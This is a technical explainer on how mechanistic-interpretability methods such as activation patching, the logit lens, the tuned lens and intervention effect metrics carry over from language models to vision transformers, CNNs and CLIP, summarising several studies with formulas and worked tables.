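# Adapting language-model interpretability methods to image inputs

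## What the language-model methods assume and what an image changes

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Some of the earliest work studied image classifiers, but most researchers now study language models, which continue a text one word or word-piece at a time. Four of the field's methods are widely used on language models: activation patching, the logit lens, attribution patching and circuit discovery. All four can in principle be applied to any layered network, but in practice they also need a good pair of inputs to compare and an output that a person can read. Both are much easier to get with text than with images.

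### How image models work

A vision transformer classifies an image with nearly the same machinery that a language model applies to text. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024), a forum post that introduced a software library for such work, describes the steps. The network first cuts the image into a grid of non-overlapping squares called image patches, which are unrelated to the "patching" in "activation patching". An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 image patches (14 by 14) if each is 16 pixels wide, or 49 (7 by 7) if each is 32 pixels wide. A 16-pixel image patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network flattens these into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that the transformer carries for that position. It adds a position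 embedding, which records where in the grid the square came from, and puts one extra token, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 or 50 tokens.

The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer, which consists of several attention heads, moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the token. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a block does this to the vector z at one position:

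z → z + (attention output) → z + (attention output) + (MLP output)

The running sum is called the residual stream, and every head and MLP in the network reads from it and adds to it. After the last block, a single linear layer takes the CLS token and computes one score, or logit, per class. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, computes 1,000 logits. The linear layer does not take the image patch tokens as input, so they can affect the logits only by passing information to the CLS token through attention.

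A convolutional network (CNN) has no tokens. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly each filter responds at each location. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, and each filter's place in the layer is a channel. A layer's activation is a stack of these grids, such as 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid. Later layers usually have more channels and coarser grids. A typical classifier ends by averaging each channel over its grid and passing the averages to a linear layer. So a CNN usually has neither a CLS token nor a vector of fixed length that runs from the first layer to the last. Researchers can intervene by replacing a whole channel, one grid location across all channels, or a single number.

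CLIP is a pair of networks, one that encodes images and one that encodes text. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, place it among the non-generative models, which match images with text and produce neither. Training pulls the embedding of an image (its output vector) towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest similarity

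s(k) = (v · t(k)) / (|v| |t(k)|)

where v is the image embedding and t(k) the embedding of the text for class k. The image encoder is often itself a vision transformer, so for interpretability the main novelty is at the output, where the list of classes is whatever the user types.

### The four methods on one sentence

Given the text "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the likely continuation. Sentences like these are a standard test case in language-model interpretability.

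**Activation patching** takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the sentence with the changed name. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last word, with its value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "John" back towards "Mary", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual effect metric, which measures how far the answer moved, is the difference between the logits of the two names.

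Researchers also copy in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This finds the activations that are necessary for the answer, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run finds those that are sufficient to restore it. Suppose two heads both carry the name and the model needs only one. Restoring one of them brings the answer back, but damaging one has no effect, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, damaging either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one achieves little.

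**The logit lens** applies a language model's final matrix to the residual-stream vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. That matrix normally turns the last residual-stream vector into one logit for each vocabulary entry. In the example, one could look for the layer at which the logit for "Mary" overtakes the logit for "John". Lin and colleagues class the method as a passive diagnostic tool, in contrast to causal interventions such as patching. The matrix may extract a name from layer 6 that later layers don't use.

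**Attribution patching** is a faster approximation of activation patching, which needs one run for every activation tested. It estimates the effects of all activations from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to each activation. Each estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values, which is often not true in neural networks.

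**Circuit discovery** looks for the circuit, the connected subgraph of components that performs a task. Lin and colleagues point out that causal tracing (activation patching from clean to corrupted) identifies individual components that matter for the task but does not automatically extract this subgraph. Researchers typically test the connections between components one at a time, replacing what each connection transmits with its value from the corrupted run and discarding the connection if the output hardly changes. They then disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. For the sentence above, they would hope to find heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other one.

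### What the sentence provides for free

Three of these methods compare two inputs, and the name swap is an unusually good comparison. Both versions are ordinary English, and the model determines in much the same way that the text is English, that the sentence is unfinished and that a person's name should come next. Exchanging activations between the runs leaves that shared computation mostly undisturbed, so it mainly affects which name the model predicts.

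Images have no equivalent of a word that one can take out and replace, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Turning a cat into a dog requires changing thousands of pixels together while keeping the light, the sofa and the shadow on the sofa plausible. Covering the cat with a grey rectangle, blurring it or adding noise is much easier and removes the evidence of the cat, but it also produces a picture unlike the photographs in the training data. If the logit for "tabby cat" then falls, the cause may be the missing cat or the unfamiliar grey rectangle.

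In the talk abstract *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the field's neglect of multimodal models to the lack of effective ways to corrupt an image. Rudman has a reason to favor this explanation, since the talk presents a new corruption method, but the difficulty is real. The closest equivalent to the name swap is a matched pair of natural-looking images that differ mainly in one property, such as the same room with and without the cat. Finding, photographing or generating such pairs takes more work than typing a second name.

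The name swap also keeps every position aligned. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sentence has 13 tokens, and the ninth is a name in both versions. "The output of this head at position 9" therefore refers to the same role in each run. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the first eight positions are identical in the two runs, and the researcher has only five positions left to search.

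In a vision transformer, attention runs in all directions. Joseph and Nanda note that such a network therefore lacks the "time" that a language transformer has, that the direction of information flow can be unclear, and that some of the original techniques break as a result. A change to one image patch can reach every position after a single attention layer. Two separate photographs also do not line up. The patch that holds a cat's ear in one may hold a cushion in the other, so copying the activation across puts information about the cushion where the ear should be. A single ear may also span four patches. In a CNN, one can avoid choosing a location by replacing a whole channel, but this also copies the other image's layout.

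The CLS token does not have this problem because it plays the same role in every image. Joseph and Nanda used activation patching to change the CLS token's entry in the output of one attention head (Layer 11, Head 4), which switched a network's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. According to their post, that entry gathers information about the cat's ears and face from the image patches. The result shows that a single head can change a prediction. It is weaker evidence of where the network recognised the cat, because by then the information had already moved from the image patches to the CLS token. Joseph and Nanda left open whether the head does the same for other images containing both animals, and what the full circuit is.

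Results are also harder to read for an image classifier. A language model has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries, which it uses for both inputs and outputs. An image classifier has no input vocabulary, and its only output vocabulary is its set of classes. Joseph and Nanda call ImageNet's 1,000 classes a "makeshift" dictionary. Their example is a yellow image patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet has a class for the goldfinch but none for yellow or for wings, so a method that reports in ImageNet classes cannot distinguish these possibilities. When Joseph and Nanda read predictions from a picture of children, the network predicted "abaya", which they attributed partly to bias and partly to having so few classes to cover everything.

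ImageNet's labels are also coarse because each photograph has only one. A picture of a man eating a burrito is labelled "burrito", so there is no label for checking a reading of the man, his shirt or the cutlery. The choice of effect metric is less obvious too. In a language model, the metric can compare two tokens, such as "Mary" and "John", but ImageNet has dozens of dog breeds, so someone who replaces a cat with a dog has to decide which breeds to include.

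CLIP loosens the restriction, since the user can add "yellow" and "wing" to the list. The result then depends on the list, and CLIP will rank the candidates even if none of them fits. Joseph and Nanda suspect that CLIP is easier to interpret than an ordinary vision transformer because captions are more precise than class names, but they say this is unproven. DINO, another family of vision transformers, learns from unlabelled images, so it has no class names at its output unless someone trains a classifier on top.

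Finally, the sentence is short. For a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads (144 heads), the table gives the number of patched runs needed to test every head at every position for one pair of inputs.

| Input | Positions | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, from the changed name onwards | 5 | 720 |
| The whole sentence | 13 | 1,872 |
| 224 × 224 image, image patches of size 32, plus CLS | 50 | 7,200 |
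| 224 × 224 image, image patches of size 16, plus CLS | 197 | 28,368 |

Attention maps grow even faster, with the square of the number of positions. One head's map has 2,500 entries at 50 positions and 38,809 at 197. The small networks released with Joseph and Nanda's post, trained by their collaborators Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh, include one with image patches of size 32. Readers can inspect its attention maps in a browser-based viewer, whereas the maps at size 16 were too large to display easily. Networks with larger patches are easier to study but less accurate.

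Having many positions also makes it harder to detect what the network relies on. The changed name in the sentence occupies one token, while a cat may cover forty image patches, several of which may be enough to identify it. As with the two interchangeable heads, removing any one patch may do nothing, even though removing all forty would change the answer. A map of single-patch effects can then be almost blank for an object that the network relies on completely. The researcher therefore has to decide how many patches to change together, which is hardly an issue with a one-word name.

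### Does vision need methods of its own?

Joseph and Nanda asked in their post whether interpretability for images and other non-text inputs is really that different from interpretability for language, and answered "yes and no". Many techniques carry over because both kinds of model are transformers. Their list of exceptions includes two-way attention, the CLS token, the lack of a dictionary, the choice of image-patch size, and the variety of training objectives, which may leave different structures inside otherwise similar networks. They also argued that extending this research beyond language is "crucial" for safety because advanced AI systems will handle more than text.

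One commenter objected to that word, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so it was odd to treat branching out as urgent. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where plants will eventually be needed in many countries, but nobody should worry about that until one plant works. The commenter agreed that researchers should check for extra obstacles in vision and that studying a variety of cases was a reasonable way to diversify the research, but saw no reason to expect that key methods would work on language and fail on images. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and that the objection might change how she presented the project.

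Another reply defended the work differently, arguing that some general insights may be easier to find in images. Image generators are far smaller than language models of comparable ability, and for some image models the correct output is known exactly. An autoencoder, for example, should reproduce its input, whereas nobody knows the ideal logits for text. The reply also suggested that language may be misleadingly easy to read. Researchers choose a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object, and look for its circuit, but a network may rely on many useful concepts that have no name. This problem is harder to avoid with images because people have so few settled ideas about how to break a picture into parts.

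Joseph went further and proposed that language might be the special case, related to other modalities roughly as algebra is to abstract algebra. She called this an intuition that still needed formalising. She eventually wanted a single framework for all modalities, and thought vision research was just at an earlier stage than language research.

The two sides agreed more about method than about priorities. The fusion comparison only works if the methods will mostly transfer, and Joseph and Nanda thought that most of them would. It was unclear how much the exceptions matter. Researchers will need to run more careful experiments with the same tools if an image only makes a good comparison harder to construct, but they will need to rebuild the tools if a blurred or misaligned image changes what a patching result means. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence either way, and the post described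 its results as preliminary.

In her follow-up post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph kept to the existing tools and described her software project as infrastructure for circuit-based work on vision and multimodal models. She was unsure how much of this work was rediscovering older results on causal inference.

Lin and colleagues surveyed the field a year after the exchange and took a position between the two sides. They found that language-model methods extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, particularly in studies that treat visual and textual inputs alike. But they thought that interpreting visual embeddings in terms people understand called for new methods, and that extracting task-specific circuits from these models was still an open problem. Their survey covers models that combine images with text, including CLIP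 and image generators, so its conclusions apply only in part to a plain image classifier, which has no text component.

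## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens needs only one run on one image, so it doesn't require a comparison image. Its output is harder to adapt, because an image classifier has few classes in which to express intermediate predictions. The classifier also normally applies its final layer only to the CLS token, whereas a language model applies its final matrix at every position.

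### Following the CLS token

The simplest version of the method on a vision transformer reads the CLS token after each block. The researcher runs the network on an image and stores the CLS token's residual-stream vector h(l) after block l. The network's final normalisation layer (LayerNorm) then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Finally the classifier head, a matrix W with one row per class, turns the normalised vector into logits:

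logits(l) = W · LayerNorm(h(l))

Applying the final normalisation and classification head to the CLS token after the last block gives the network's real output. Applying them after an earlier block gives the output the network would produce if the remaining blocks added nothing to the CLS token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method this way for language models. Leaving out the normalisation can change which class ranks first, because the learned rescaling differs between entries of the token's vector.

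The classification head is trained only on the last block's output, so a poor prediction from block 6 of 12 has two possible explanations. The CLS token may not contain the class yet, or it may contain it in a form that the head cannot read. The head ranks all 1,000 classes even when applied before block 1, where the CLS token is the same vector for every image and therefore has no information about the image.

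Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used this version to study what changes when a network is fine-tuned on degraded photographs. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, they used Gaussian blur and noise, not attacks designed to fool the network. They fine-tuned a separate copy of ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel image patches) for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise, using 10,000 images per copy. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original network to 75.3% for the copy tuned on the strongest blur. Gains from tuning on blur did not transfer to noise, or vice versa.

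Using the logit lens, Gao and colleagues found that all the copies began with about the same probability for the correct class, but the copies tuned on the strongest damage gave it a higher probability than the others in the middle-to-late layers. Among images where the correct class ranked first at some layer, it did so earlier in the tuned copies, and this was clearer for blur than for noise. Gao and colleagues took this to mean that the tuned networks can identify the class at earlier layers. But fine-tuning also changes the weights that produce the middle-layer vectors, so those vectors may just have moved closer to the form that the head can read. The logit lens cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

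### A class map from the image patches

All tokens in a vision transformer have the same length, so the head also accepts image-patch tokens. Applying it to each one gives a coarse map, typically 14 by 14, of either the top class at each location or the score of one chosen class.

This second step is less secure. Training adjusts the head to classify the final CLS token, and nothing requires an image-patch token to represent "zebra" in the same way. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found signs that the two kinds of token often represent information differently. They measured the cosine similarity between CLS and image-patch tokens in several networks and found that the normalisation before each attention layer reduces it, in some networks to below zero. In a large DINOv2 model, some vector entries were large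 for image-patch tokens and almost zero for the CLS token, and the two kinds shared fewer of their largest entries in deeper blocks. Fitting a head to CLS tokens does little to determine sensible weights for entries that are almost zero in those tokens.

Some networks have no CLS token and average the image-patch tokens instead. If the network normalises the tokens x(i) before averaging them, the logit for class k, with weights w(k), splits exactly into one term per image patch:

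w(k) · (1/N) Σ x(i) = (1/N) Σ w(k) · x(i)

The map at the last layer then averages to the real logit. Training still constrains only the average, so a strongly positive score in one corner can cancel a strongly negative one elsewhere. The same identity holds for a CNN that averages its last feature maps. The lens usually doesn't work on a CNN's earlier layers, because their number of channels doesn't match the classifier's matrix.

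Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, gave the first systematic account of such readings. They project tokens onto what they call the class embedding space, and treat each row of the head as a prototype of its class. Their formula multiplies the token by the head directly, with no final normalisation. To score a reading, they sort the classes by logit, take the position k of the correct class, counting from zero, and compute its identifiability:

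r = 1 − k / (number of classes)

A score of 1 means that the correct class ranked first, but with 1,000 classes, even a score of 0.9 ranks it only about 100th. Vilas and colleagues therefore also reported the share of image-patch tokens that scored exactly 1. In the last block, this was 60.7% for a network with 32-pixel image patches, 67.0% for one with 16-pixel patches and 72.6% for a deeper one. The share was lowest, at 52.1%, for the network that averages its image-patch tokens, which is consistent with only the average having to be right.

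In the 32-pixel network, at least one image-patch token ranked the correct class first for 95.6% of images, although the network classified only 81.7% correctly. Vilas and colleagues concluded that misclassified images still contain information about the correct class. That is plausible, and a randomly initialised network did much worse, but the first figure counts a success if any of 49 tokens is right, while the second allows only one prediction per image. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also counted how often a wrong but reasonable class ranked first in at least one token.

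To test where the readings come from, they then set the attention between different image patches to zero. The share of correct tokens in the 32-pixel network fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, close to chance. Cutting the attention between the image patches and the CLS token left that share unchanged. So image-patch tokens build up their class information from one another rather than from the CLS token, although zeroing so much attention also disrupts the network in other ways.

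This exchange of information between tokens makes the map a less reliable guide to where the object is. Using images with outlined objects, Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class appeared earlier and more strongly in the object's tokens, but that background tokens also scored highly for it in the deeper blocks. When they removed the object's patches from the input, its class still ranked first for 38.7% of background tokens, down from 56.2%. A background token can therefore indicate "zebra" either because attention has copied information from the zebra or because zebras often appear in grassland.

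### When the map comes out backwards

Vilas and colleagues tested the method on seven networks. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested it on 51 in *The Explainability Illusion* and found that it fails on many of them. For each image, they averaged the correct class's score over the object's tokens and over the background tokens, after applying the final normalisation wherever the network has one. They then counted how often the object's average was higher. For most classifiers they read the layer before the last, because the last block's image-patch tokens do not affect the training loss.

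Nineteen of the 25 classifiers gave maps that scored the object higher than the background in more than two-thirds of images. Two gave maps that were close to uninformative, and four gave inverted maps, which usually scored the background higher. The table compares some of the classifiers. In their names, Ti, B and L stand for tiny, base and large, and the number is the width of an image patch in pixels.

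| Classifier | Images where the object outscores the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1% | 78.9% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |

The first two rows have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy. The networks trained with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, gave inverted maps. Maps can also vary by subject. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the object scored higher than the background for most things other than animals. For animals, the map was close to uninformative, so a researcher who checked it on chairs and then used it on dogs would be misled.

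Schaffer and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer toy transformer, that the training loss cannot determine which kind of map the network produces. Their proof uses a number α that scales what the attention layer copies to the CLS token. Every positive α and every α of −1 or below can give the best possible classifier, with identical logits. Positive values give maps that favour the object on average, and these negative values give inverted maps, but a very large α of either sign makes the map uninformative. Roughly, inverted maps are possible because the image-patch tokens can hold the evidence with its sign reversed, provided the attention layer reverses it again when copying it to the CLS token. The toy model does not predict what a full-sized network will do. However, in experiments with small 12-layer transformers on synthetic images, training runs that differed only in random seed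 sometimes produced opposite kinds of map.

The design of the attention layers also matters. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-B/16 networks that differed in how they encode the position of an image patch, and used the class maps to segment images without further training. Their own method restricts most attention heads to patches in a fixed direction, such as those to the right. It beat the best rival encoding by about one percentage point in classification accuracy, but by at least 22% in mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. Their best explanation is that unrestricted attention in deep layers separates a token's content from its original location.

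Researchers therefore need to check a class map on images with known object outlines, using the same network and the same kinds of object, before relying on it. The CLS reading avoids this problem, at least at the last layer, because the head was trained on that token.

### Finding a vocabulary

Even an accurate reading can only list classes that the classifier has learned, so any broader concept is the reader's interpretation. Vilas and colleagues applied the head to the weights of the MLP layers to find which classes are promoted by each vector that an MLP can add to the residual stream. One vector in layer 11 of a ViT-B/16 mainly promoted "boathouse", "paddle", "water buffalo" and "gondola". A person would guess that the concept is "water", but ImageNet has no such class. Another vector promoted "guinea pig", "beaver", "hare", "hamster" and "catamaran", and a guess based on the four mammals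 would leave out "catamaran".

With CLIP, the researcher can choose any texts as candidate labels for an intermediate token. The researcher passes the token through the final normalisation and the projection into the shared image-text space, then computes its cosine similarity with the embedding of each text. Some image-segmentation methods label image patches in this way. *Puzzle* (2026), for instance, uses models that match each patch of an aerial or satellite image against the names of the candidate classes. As with whole images, the result depends on which texts the researcher chooses.

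CLIP's maps are also the least reliable in Schaffer and colleagues' comparison. All 26 models trained to match images with captions gave inverted maps. For the original CLIP with 16-pixel image patches, the object outscored the background in only 2% of images. Earlier researchers had noticed the effect and corrected it, often by altering the last attention block. Schaffer and colleagues object that this correction assumes the tokens should line up with the text. Their objection hardly matters for segmentation, where only the quality of the labels counts, but it matters for interpretability because a corrected map describes an altered network.

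DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family, can be read only through a head trained afterwards on labelled images. The official head complicates the method because it takes both the CLS token and the average of the image-patch tokens as input. Schaffer and colleagues put each image-patch token in the CLS token's place and kept the average unchanged. As a check, they trained new heads on the CLS token only. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point, and the share of images with object-favouring maps moved by at most 5.1 points, so their results did not depend much on the choice of head. But both kinds of head were trained on ImageNet's labels, so the readings are again limited to ImageNet's classes.

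### Rendering a component's contribution as an image

Another option is to turn the internal vector into a picture rather than words. Diffusion Lens, an earlier method, did this for the text encoders of image generators. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation, and passes the result to the diffusion model, which produces the image.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, tried Diffusion Lens on the large CLIP image encoder used by the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. The encoder has 48 blocks with 16 attention heads each, and they tested it on eight ImageNet photographs. The method worked reasonably well on the whole residual stream, with the generated pictures starting to resemble the input at around layer 30. It mostly failed on the outputs of single heads, many of which gave similar pictures that had little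 to do with the photograph. This is probably because one head's output is only a small part of the sum that the generator normally receives, so on its own it doesn't resemble the embeddings the generator was trained on.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens keeps the rest of the sum in place. The researcher runs the encoder on the photograph and on an image of random noise, and stores the activations from both runs. In a third run, on the noise image, the chosen head's output x* is replaced by

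x(new) = x* + α (x − x*)

where x is the head's output for the photograph. With α = 1 this would be ordinary activation patching. Takatsuki and colleagues set α to 100, which exaggerates the difference between photograph and noise a hundredfold, because low values gave noisy pictures. They also fix the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their noise-run values. The chosen head can then affect the final embedding only directly, and the diffusion model turns that embedding into a picture.

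To test whether the pictures can be used to find heads that matter, Takatsuki and colleagues added an object, such as a flower, to photographs. A vision-language model then classified each head's picture by whether its main subject was a flower. Ablating the heads whose pictures were classified as showing a flower moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the photograph without the flower. This worked almost as well as ablating heads chosen by directly measuring the effect of ablating them, and better than ablating random heads from the same layers. In a separate test, ablating heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to change the output more, though some of these heads had little effect. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that other components compensate when such a head is ablated.

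These tests support using the pictures as a rough guide to what a late head contributes, but not reading their details, because the flower test used only a yes-or-no answer about the main subject. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the steering may change the content and that the diffusion model can introduce artifacts. A diffusion model has learned to produce plausible images, so it may supply a background, a texture or even a whole object that the embedding does not specify. Experiments in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) produced images that look completely different but have nearly the same embedding, so a rendered picture is one of many that would fit. Early heads are hard to see with this method because much of their influence passes through later layers, which the procedure holds fixed. The method also needs an image generator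 that accepts the encoder's output, and most classifiers have none.

### Has anyone tuned the lens for images?

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens works poorly on several language models. Its readings systematically favour some words over others, and layers may represent the same information differently. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l), before the usual normalisation and head:

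tuned logits(l) = W · LayerNorm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts the correction so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The corrected readings predicted text better than the logit lens did and were much less biased.

The tuned lens drew partly on vision research, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which cites a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio. That study trained linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to stored activations) on the intermediate layers of CNN image classifiers. The tuned lens instead keeps the model's own head rather than learning a new one for each layer. In a language model with 50,000 vocabulary entries and vectors of length 768, this cuts the learned matrix from 38.4 million numbers to about 590,000. For an image classifier with vectors of the same length and 1,000 ImageNet classes, a new head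 would have only 768,000 numbers, so the saving is small. The tuned lens still has the advantage of being trained to match the network's own answers, including its mistakes, whereas a probe trained on the true labels can learn to classify images in ways the network does not.

Few published tests, if any, apply a tuned lens to a stand-alone vision transformer. The nearest case is *LatentLens* (2026), which covers language models that receive image tokens from a vision encoder. It trained a tuned lens on the image positions only, with 2,000 images and about 1.15 million tokens. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the plain logit lens on one combination of models and lower on the other three.

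That result does not rule out a tuned lens for the CLS token of a classifier, where the final class probabilities are an obvious training target. Image-patch tokens have no such target. If each one had to match the prediction for the whole image, the lens would learn to predict "zebra" even for patches of grass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns more generally that a tuned lens can hide intermediate steps by making early readings resemble the final output.

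### Readable information may go unused

If a classifier reads only the CLS token, the image-patch tokens that leave the last block cannot affect its prediction. Yet in the networks that Vilas and colleagues tested, the class predictions read from most of these tokens ranked the correct class first.

In earlier layers, the architecture does not determine whether a token with a clear reading contributes to the final prediction. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that information that later layers depend on may never appear among the top-ranked outputs. For example, an edge detector in layer 2 could be essential for recognising a zebra without raising the logit for any class.

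Vilas and colleagues tested whether the 32-pixel network uses the class information that can be read from its tokens. They trained linear probes on every token, then removed tokens in order of how well the probes identified the class. In some layers the probes were more accurate than the class projection, but their scores did not predict which tokens the network needed. An importance map based on the network's own head predicted this better, but it relied on gradients of the projected CLS score, so the result does not show that the simpler map of class readings would also work. In language models, Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the model's activations and found that those important to the tuned lens also tended to matter to the model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports cases where probes and activation patching disagree in a vision transformer trained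 to count objects.

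## Measuring an intervention's effect on a vision model

To find out whether a network uses the information in a token, a researcher has to change part of the image or an activation and compare the outputs with and without the change. An effect metric reduces an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits to one number. The choice of metric matters because the same intervention can show an effect on one metric and none on another.

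### The metrics and their formulas

Call the class under study the target class t, and let z(k) be the logit for class k out of K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all classes j

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Target logit | z(t) |
| Difference between two logits | z(t) − z(c), where c is a contrast class |
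| Target logit minus the mean logit | z(t) − (1/K) Σ z(k) |
| Target probability | p(t) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_clean(k) · log(p_clean(k) / p(k)) |
| Accuracy retained | accuracy after the intervention / accuracy before |
| Cosine change of the embedding | 1 − cos(v, v′) |
| Change in a chosen feature | f′ − f |

The measures in the last two rows don't require a classifier. In them, v and v′ are the network's embeddings of the image before and after the intervention, and f and f′ are the activations of an internal feature.

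Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the target logit by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged, so a higher target logit doesn't always mean the network's answer has changed. Subtracting another class's logit, or the mean logit, cancels any such shift. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out, the difference between two logits also equals the log-odds between the two answers. If the dog logit is 2 lower than the cat logit, the odds of dog over cat are exp(−2), or about 0.14 to 1.

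KL divergence compares all the class probabilities from the two runs. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, but it doesn't show which class gained probability. If the clean run is almost certain of the target class t, KL divergence is roughly −log p(t), where p(t) is the target's probability in the intervened run, so it depends on little else. KL divergence also treats one run as the reference. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant that suits comparisons with no natural reference. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) uses it to compare the class probabilities of different vision transformers.

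### The normalised score

A logit difference that rises by 6 may be a large or a small effect, depending on how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Researchers therefore often divide by that gap. For any metric m,

score = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 4 in the patched run, the score is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The score is negative if the patch pushes the output further from the clean value, and above 1 if it overshoots. KL divergence is 0 in the clean run by definition, so its score simplifies to 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted).

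The same patch can score differently on another metric. If the network had only these two classes, logit differences of 6, −2 and 4 would give target probabilities of 0.998, 0.119 and 0.982. The patch would score 0.98 on probability rather than 0.75 on logit difference, because the probability is already close to 1 at a logit difference of 4.

Small denominators can also make the score misleading. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), a study of language models, leaves one of its metrics unnormalised because dividing by a very small value can give noisy results. With images, the denominator is small whenever the corruption barely affects the answer, for instance because enough of the cat is still visible. Suppose a second image has logit differences of 1.0 (clean), 0.9 (corrupted) and 0.4 (patched). Its score is −5, and averaging it with the first image's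 0.75 gives about −2.1. Summing the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives 0.68, which describes the pair much better. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies this score to a vision-language model, reports that no sample had a denominator below one millionth. This check rules out division by almost zero, but the second image here would pass it with a denominator of 0.1.

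Researchers also use normalised scores to summarise whole circuits. The best-known language-model circuit, which handles sentences like the one about John and Mary, reportedly explains 87% of the logit difference between the names. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that such figures depend heavily on how experimenters set up the ablation, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

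### One intervention, several answers

Suppose patching one activation in a three-class classifier changes the logits for dog, cat and truck from (2, 4, 0) to (4, 6, 0).

| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Dog minus cat | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Dog minus truck | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Dog minus the mean logit | 0 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| Dog probability | 0.117 | 0.119 | +0.002 |
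| KL divergence from the first run | 0 | 0.018 | +0.018 |
| Top class | cat | cat | none |

The activation carried evidence for an animal rather than a vehicle, but not for a dog rather than a cat. A researcher who looked only at the dog logit might conclude that the activation helps the network recognise dogs in particular, while one who looked only at the difference between the dog and cat logits would conclude that it does nothing. The dog probability hardly changed because the cat class, which has most of the probability, gained just as much in its logit. The truck probability fell by a factor of seven, but it was already so small that the KL divergence is also small.

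Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because it cancels shared effects of this kind. Their example is an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head matters to the model, but it doesn't help choose between John and Mary. The argument is less clear for images, because detecting an animal may be a step towards recognising a dog, and a researcher who wants the whole mechanism would not want the metric to cancel that step.

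Zhang and Nanda also advise against probability as a metric, because it can miss components that work against the correct answer. They studied two attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one head lowered it by 0.022, below their detection cut-off of 0.027. When they replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

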